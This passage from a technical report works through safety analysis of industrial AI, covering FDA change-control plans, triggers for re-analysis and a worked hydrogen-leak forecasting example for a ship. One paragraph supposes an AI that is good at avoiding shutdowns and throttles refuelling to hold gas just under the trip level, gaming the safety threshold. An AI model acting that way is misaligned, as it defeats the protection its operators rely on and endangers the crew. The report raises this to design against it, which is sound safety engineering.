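Degraded operation means running with some equipment out of service. If technicians bypass the tank's trip for three days a year and the AI causes one dangerous rise a year, the bypass adds about 0.008 overflows a year, bringing the total to about 0.018, or one overflow every 55 years instead of every 100. A simple rule would be to switch the AI off during the bypass and have an operator hold the level well below the limit.

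For short-lived changes like these, IET draws an analogy with the "toolbox talk", a briefing on changed conditions held just before a job starts. A shift supervisor could use one to tell the crew which safeguards are missing that day and what the AI may do in the meantime.

### Approving some changes in advance

In the United States, medical device manufacturers can get permission for certain changes before they make them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a predetermined change control plan together with the device. If the manufacturer follows the plan, it doesn't need a new application for each change.

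FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which FDA's 2025 edition keeps:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes and says whether people or software will make them, and whether every device will get the same change.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the model, test it against criteria set in advance, and install the update.
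- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that marks possible lung tumours on scans for a radiologist. Its plan might let the company retrain the model on more scans of the same kind, or let the software accept images from another make of scanner. The FDA lists both types of change as examples of suitable changes. A plan may also cover a group of patients within the approved population for whom the company previously had too little data.

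A plan can't cover a change that takes the device outside its intended use. FDA also expects most changes to the indications for use, which describe the condition and the patients, to need separate review. *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini of a related draft for all medical devices, lists changes that require new clinical data or add a new patient population as generally unsuitable for a plan. In this report's terms, a plan covers changes within a deployment mode but not a move to another. The company could use its plan to improve the tumour software, but almost certainly not to let the software issue diagnoses without a radiologist.

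The limits have legal force even though the guidance is not binding. If a retrained model fails the criteria, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. FDA says a device that departs from its plan would generally count as adulterated and misbranded, which can lead to seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan generally requires a new application. FDA will consider updates that software makes automatically, but suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them.

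Language models are harder to fit into this arrangement because their answers are harder to score. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that FDA's guidance sets no validation thresholds for language models that judge other models' output. FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI suggests that manufacturers could repeat benchmark tests on modified devices.

### Would such plans work in industrial plants?

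The idea also appears outside medicine. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC mention a "pre-determined change control and notification process" for nuclear AI, and *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) describes a similar provision in the EU's AI Act. IEC 61508 also requires an impact analysis before a company modifies a safety-related system.

A plan for the solvent tank might allow engineers to retrain the AI once a year on data from the same sensors. The new version would have to pass tests on 300 simulated disturbances that the developers have never seen, including some with a stuck gauge. It would then have to run for two weeks without control of the valves. The plan would not cover new valves, wider limits or any change to the trip.

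Such plans are harder to use outside medicine for two reasons. A device manufacturer can test one product on thousands of patient records, while a plant may have a unique pipe layout and very few records of dangerous events. In many industries, no regulator approves each product change as FDA does, so the company would both write the plan and judge its own results. An independent assessor should at least approve the criteria and keep the test cases.

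The plan should also require a comparison of every new version with the original. If each version may make 5 per cent more errors than the one before, ten updates can raise the error rate by 63 per cent even though each stays within that limit.

With these additions, the idea works well for narrow, testable changes to controllers and classifiers, but poorly for an agent whose tools and tasks keep changing, because nobody can describe those changes precisely enough to test them in advance.

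### When to repeat the analysis

A new model version should always prompt a review, but many mode changes happen without a new version. The triggers below are a proposal, not taken from a standard. The plant should assign each measurement to a named person, because otherwise nobody may notice that the mode has changed.

| Trigger | What to measure | When to repeat the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| New data connection | Actual network links and data transfers, compared monthly with the diagram in the analysis | Any link is missing from the diagram, or a forbidden connection succeeds in a test |
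| New user | Job roles of the people who open the tool, and how often they use it during disturbances | Someone in a new role uses it, or an operator uses an offline tool during a disturbance |
| New authority to act | Every command and record change that the AI's account permits | The account permits anything that the analysts assumed it could not do |
| Shift in inputs | Weekly share of inputs outside the range of the training data, and the gap between the AI's output and a simple independent calculation | Either figure exceeds the limit set from the original tests |
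| Rising acceptance rate | Share of advice that operators reject, and share that later review shows to be wrong | Operators reject too little advice to catch the assumed share of errors (below 5.4 per cent if 6 per cent is wrong and they should catch nine in ten) |
| Loss of a safeguard | Hours that each alarm, trip or backup is out of service, and any overdue tests | A safeguard is out of service for longer than the analysts assumed, or someone removes it or changes its settings |

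After a change, the analyst can first repeat the four tests that determine the deployment mode. If none of the answers has changed, it may be enough to update only the affected failure modes and test results. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) describes how medical device makers link each part of a safety analysis to the relevant requirements, software and test evidence so they can identify what a change affects. If any answer has changed, the old failure rates and safeguards need fresh evidence, even if the software is identical.

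## What does a complete analysis look like for one AI system across the modes?

A ship that runs on compressed hydrogen takes on fuel through a pipe from the shore, and the connection can leak. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Niclas Flehmig, Mary Ann Lundteigen and Shen Yin of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology describe an AI they designed to forecast where the gas will spread. They propose using it only to advise an operator, but the same model could do at least four other jobs there, one for each of the other deployment modes.

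### The system

Hydrogen has no colour or smell, ignites very easily, and burns in air at concentrations from 4 per cent (the lower flammability limit) to 75 per cent. The main concern is the tank connection space, a closed room inside the ship where the fuel line meets the tank. *Hydrogen leaks in partially confined spaces* re-investigates an accident in which hydrogen leaked inside an ammonia plant and exploded, killing two people and destroying a building 100 metres long.

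In the proposed design, a conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps when the sensors measure 4 per cent. Operators in a remote control room can also trigger it by hand. Ordinary sensors show them only the present concentration, and a physical simulation of the cloud takes hours. The AI produces a forecast in seconds, using two models:

- The leak-rate model consists of seven small neural networks. When any of 29 sensors passes 0.9 per cent, the networks use the next ten seconds of readings to estimate how many grams of hydrogen escape per second. The system then keeps that estimate for the rest of the leak.
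- The cloud model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a range with every prediction. From the time, the leak rate and a position in the room, it calculates a concentration, even where there is no sensor.

The operator sees a map of the forecast and a map of its uncertainty. As the forecast approaches 4 per cent, the display recommends measures such as slower refuelling or more ventilation, and the operator decides whether to take them.

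### What the test errors mean

Flehmig and colleagues found no open data from a ship's tank connection space, so they used data from hydrogen releases in a channel 5.8 metres long and open at one end. They had 22 experiments and 10 simulations. Six of the simulations copy experiments, which leaves 26 distinct leaks. They used four experiments for the final test. An analyst should ask whether the training data included a simulated copy of any of those four, because that would make the test too easy.

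On average, the leak-rate estimate was wrong by 0.052 grams per second and the forecast hydrogen concentration by 1.76 percentage points (0.0176 as a volume fraction). Two tables in the paper have the wrong units. One gives the highest measured concentration as 0.31 per cent, which must mean 31 per cent, and the other gives leak rates in kilograms per second instead of grams per second. A caption also describes the leak-rate model's average error as an underestimate, but by the caption's definition of error it is an overestimate.

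An error of 1.76 points is 44 per cent of the flammability limit. That figure assumes that the cloud model receives the true leak rate, which nobody knows during a real leak. With the estimated rate, the average error rises to 2.49 points, or 62 per cent of the limit. If the model forecasts a concentration of 2.5 per cent, the actual concentration could easily be 5 per cent.

Flehmig and colleagues point out that the smaller error is close to the sensors' precision of about 1 point. This is a fair defence of the model, but it also means the sensors are coarse for this purpose. The manufacturer's manual, Xensor Integration's *TCG Sensor with usb / wifi read-out XEN-5320* (2017), gives an inaccuracy of 1 to 3 per cent of full scale and warns that the sensor is not designed to be a reliable safety device. A ship would need different sensors, and the developers would have to retest the AI with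 them.

The average error also covers mostly readings taken when the shutdown would already have acted. The test readings have a mean of 10 per cent hydrogen and a standard deviation of 4.9 points, so at least 60 per cent of them must be above the flammability limit of 4 per cent. Early warning depends on the error in the seconds before the first sensor reaches that limit, which the paper does not report separately.

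The leak-rate model severely underestimates leaks above 1 gram per second, where training data are scarce. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that the system would then understate the danger when it is greatest.

Overestimating a small leak can be dangerous too. *Numerical simulation of hydrogen dispersion in an open-ended rectangular channel* (Fossum, Åkervik and colleagues, 2024) simulated the same releases and found that leaks above roughly 0.2 grams per second mix the gas through the whole channel, while weaker ones leave a thin, rich layer under the ceiling. Below that rate, a smaller leak can produce a higher concentration at the ceiling. If the AI estimates a leak of 0.10 grams per second as 0.15, an ordinary error for this model, the map may show too little gas at the ceiling.

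The 95 per cent uncertainty ranges are cautious, since they contained 99 per cent of the test readings. They are also wide, averaging 12.8 percentage points, which is more than three times the flammability limit. They do not include the leak-rate model's error, because the cloud model treats the estimated leak rate as exact.

Finally, the forecast has to arrive in time. Fossum and colleagues found that concentrations from a leak of 0.48 grams per second levelled off after about 30 seconds. If a sensor's reading rises steadily to 12 per cent in that time, it passes 0.9 per cent after about 2 seconds and 4 per cent after 10. The leak-rate estimate becomes final at 12 seconds, after the shutdown has acted. Provisional forecasts can appear earlier, but a person could hardly use them in a few seconds. Slower leaks leave more time, but the paper reports no lead times to show how much.

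### Is the AI really separate from the shutdown?

Flehmig and colleagues place the system at usage level D of ISO/IEC TR 5469, which means it is outside the safety function and has no effect on it. They argue that the shutdown has its own conventional logic and valves, that the AI can't give commands, and that the shutdown acts at 4 per cent regardless of the forecast.

The argument is sound for the hardware. The sensors belong to the shutdown system, and the AI receives copies of their readings. If data can flow only in that direction, a fault in the AI's computer can't stop a reading from reaching the shutdown system. But the AI can't back up the shutdown system, because a sensor stuck at 0.5 per cent would give both the same wrong reading (a common-cause failure). The design includes a check for stuck signals and a monitor for unusual inputs, but neither has a concrete implementation yet,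 so an analyst can't give them credit.

The AI's effect on the demand rate is a bigger problem for the level D claim. The forecast exists to help operators avoid emergency shutdowns, and TR 5469 puts an AI that raises or lowers the demand rate at level C. Level C therefore seems the better fit, though Flehmig and colleagues do present level D as their own interpretation. The rules for level C are stricter and, for example, would not allow the model to keep learning in service.

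The forecast can also increase the demand rate on the shutdown. At a hypothetical refuelling station, two leaks a year would reach 4 per cent if nobody acted. The crew stops half of them by hand, and the shutdown fails on one demand in 100. Refuelling therefore continues into flammable gas once in 100 years, the highest frequency the company tolerates. If the forecast helps the crew stop three leaks in four, this happens once in 200 years. If the crew waits because the map shows a harmless peak of 3 per cent, and so stops only one leak in four, it happens once in 67 years.

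These rates are invented, and real ones are hard to find. The European Maritime Safety Agency's *Reliability and Safety Analysis* describes leak frequencies as highly uncertain because there is little failure data specific to hydrogen.

Waiting for the shutdown adds risk even when the shutdown works. The shutdown acts when the air at a sensor is already flammable, and the air between the sensors may contain more hydrogen. A crew that stops refuelling at 2 per cent hydrogen has a better chance of avoiding flammable gas altogether.

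### The same model in five uses

Only the advisory use comes from Flehmig and colleagues. The other four uses are illustrations set at the same imaginary station, with the same target of once in 100 years.

At the design stage, an engineer could use the cloud model to choose six sensor positions for a new ship. *Development of a Digital Twin for Hydrogen Dispersion and Safety Assessment* describes physics-based simulations that already help to place sensors at a US hydrogen production facility. The main danger is a leak from a position that was not in the cloud model's training data. In every training leak, the gas came from the same point in the ceiling, and the cloud model has no input for any other position. *A Numerical Study of the Release and Dispersion of a Buoyant Gas* (Prasad, Pitts and Yang, 2011) simulated leaks in a garage and found that leak size had a small effect on concentrations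 but leak location had a very significant one. Six sensors that are ideal for a ceiling leak may therefore miss gas from a joint on the far wall.

If the chosen sensors miss one leak in 20, neither the crew nor the shutdown reacts to that leak, and refuelling continues with flammable gas present about once in nine years. This is far worse than the effect of bad advice in the example above, but it is easier to prevent because a designer can wait hours for a physical simulation. The AI could screen hundreds of layouts, and physical simulations with leaks at every joint could then test the best few. Engineers could also release helium in the finished room as a stand-in for hydrogen, as in a laboratory study described in IMECE's *Machine Learning and Deep Learning in Safety, Reliability, and Maintenance I*.

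When the AI advises operators, the crew may wait too long to act, but following the advice can also cause problems. The training data include no fans or other active safety measures, and the leak-rate estimate doesn't change after ten seconds. Once the operator turns on a fan or slows the refuelling, the map describes conditions that no longer exist. The display should therefore mark the forecast as out of date after any such action. To prevent the crew from waiting too long, a fixed rule would require them to stop refuelling when any sensor measures 2 per cent. They could stop earlier because of the forecast, but never later. With this rule, the safety case would not need to depend on the AI being reliable.

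In AI control with independent protection, the system slows or stops refuelling by itself before the shutdown acts. If the analyst gives neither the AI nor the crew any credit, both leaks a year reach the shutdown. The shutdown's PFD then has to be 0.005 instead of 0.01. To keep the existing shutdown, the company would have to show that the AI stops at least half the leaks. It could show this if the AI stopped five leaks out of five, since an AI that misses half of them has only a 3 per cent chance of doing so. The five would have to be representative of leaks on the ship, including positions, ventilation and leak sizes that the current data barely cover.

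Another hazard is that an AI that is good at avoiding shutdowns might slow the refuelling just enough to hold the gas at a measured 3.5 per cent for an hour. The shutdown would not trigger, but with a sensor error of 1 percentage point, the true concentration could be 4.5 per cent. The AI should therefore be able to stop refuelling but not to slow it, restart it or speed it up. It should also use a different valve from the one the shutdown uses.

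As an AI safety function, the forecast would replace the measured 4 per cent as the trigger for the shutdown. The shutdown could then act before any gas became flammable. But the whole function must fail on no more than one demand in 100, even if the crew still works from measured readings. If the valves and logic take up half of that allowance, the forecast can miss at most one leak in 200. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes about 600 representative leaks without a miss.

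Even if the AI had handled all four test experiments perfectly, we could conclude only that it misses no more than 53 per cent of leaks. The 14,694 readings from those experiments don't improve this figure, because they come from only four leaks. Each release lasted one to four minutes, so a test rig could conceivably run 600, but each new room layout would need retraining and new tests. Flehmig and colleagues think models of this kind can't reach the low failure rates required of safety functions. A more sensible design would keep the measured trigger and add the forecast as a second one. If the forecast missed a leak, the shutdown would still happen at a measured 4 per cent, but the second trigger would cause some unnecessary shutdowns.

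In autonomous operation, the AI controls refuelling with nobody in the control room, and the conventional shutdown stays. The shutdown faces two demands a year and needs a PFD of 0.005, the same as under AI control when the crew got no credit. The station loses the person who could press the button if the automatic shutdown failed. The published design sends warnings about doubtful forecasts to a human supervisor and calls for manual supervision of leaks above 1 gram per second. Without a supervisor, every such warning has to stop refuelling automatically. Stopping doesn't remove the gas already in the room, so ventilation must continue and the door must stay locked until someone has measured the air.

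The completed worksheet has one row for each use:

| Use and mode | Hazard | Causal scenario | Remaining safeguards | Reliability claimed for the AI | Evidence needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing sensor positions (offline support) | Flammable gas in the tank connection space while refuelling continues | The sensors miss a leak from a position absent from the training data | Design checks; nothing after installation | None | Physical simulations of leaks at every joint; helium releases in the finished room | Use it only to screen layouts |
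| Advising the crew (operator advice) | Same | The crew waits because the forecast is too low | Stop rule at 2 per cent; automatic shutdown | None | Lead times; simulator sessions with wrong forecasts | Accept, with the stop rule |
| Stopping refuelling early (AI control with independent protection) | Same | The AI underestimates a large leak and doesn't stop refuelling | Automatic shutdown with its own valve | Stops at least half the leaks | Five representative leaks without a miss | Run a trial in which the AI can only stop refuelling |
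| Triggering the shutdown (AI safety function) | Same | The forecast stays below 4 per cent while the true concentration passes it | Crew, if it uses measured readings | Misses at most one leak in 200 | About 600 representative leaks without a miss | Reject as a replacement; consider as a second trigger |
| Running refuelling unattended (autonomous operation) | Same | A warning reaches nobody and refuelling continues | Automatic shutdown | None | Shutdown PFD of 0.005; tests of the automatic response to every warning | Postpone until the trial and these tests succeed |

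Every row has the same hazard and the same model weaknesses (leaks from new positions, large leaks and faulty sensors), so the analyst has to investigate these only once. The route from a wrong forecast to the hazard, the remaining safeguards, the evidence and the decision all change with the use. The reliability claimed for the AI ranges from none to one miss in 200 leaks, although the software is identical.

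The worksheet covers a single hazard. For the others, the analyst could start from EMSA's study of hazards in generic hydrogen fuel systems on ships, which includes refuelling. Flehmig and colleagues found no dedicated maritime standard for designing hydrogen refuelling installations. For the ship's side, however, an International Maritime Organization committee has finalised interim guidelines for hydrogen as a fuel, according to IIMS's *DNV on IMO CCC 11 Interim guidelines for hydrogen as fuel*.

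### The procedure

The same steps work for other AI systems:

1. Sketch the plant without the AI. List the losses to prevent, the hazards that can lead to them and the conventional safeguards.
2. Trace every route by which the AI's output can reach the process, and use the four tests (who acts on the output, time for a check, remaining safeguards, claimed reliability) to find the deployment mode of each.
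3. Start a worksheet row for each combination of hazard and route. Work out how the hazard could arise if the output is wrong, missing or late, and also if it is right but somebody responds badly. HAZOP suits the output itself, FMEA the equipment, and STPA the commands and the people.
4. Cross out every safeguard that shares a sensor, model, simulator or data set with the AI, unless an analysis shows that the shared part can't defeat both. Cross out any person who would have too little time or who would rely on the AI's output.
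5. Set the tolerable accident frequency and use a fault tree to calculate how often the AI may fail. If the safety case claims nothing for the AI, check that the remaining safeguards meet the target without it.
6. Compare that requirement with the evidence. Convert the AI's errors into the units of the safety limit, look at the errors close to the limit and in rare conditions, and count independent events instead of individual readings.
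7. If the evidence falls short, add a safeguard that doesn't depend on AI, restrict what the output can do, or give the AI a smaller role. Then go back to step 2, because the change can create new routes and hazards.
8. Record the decision with its conditions, such as the model version, the site, the AI's permissions and the safeguards that must be in service. Name a person to check each condition.
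9. Repeat the analysis from step 2 when any condition changes. For a modified model, a plant can borrow a rule from road vehicles: ISO/PAS 8800 requires a new approval before the AI goes back into operation, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026).
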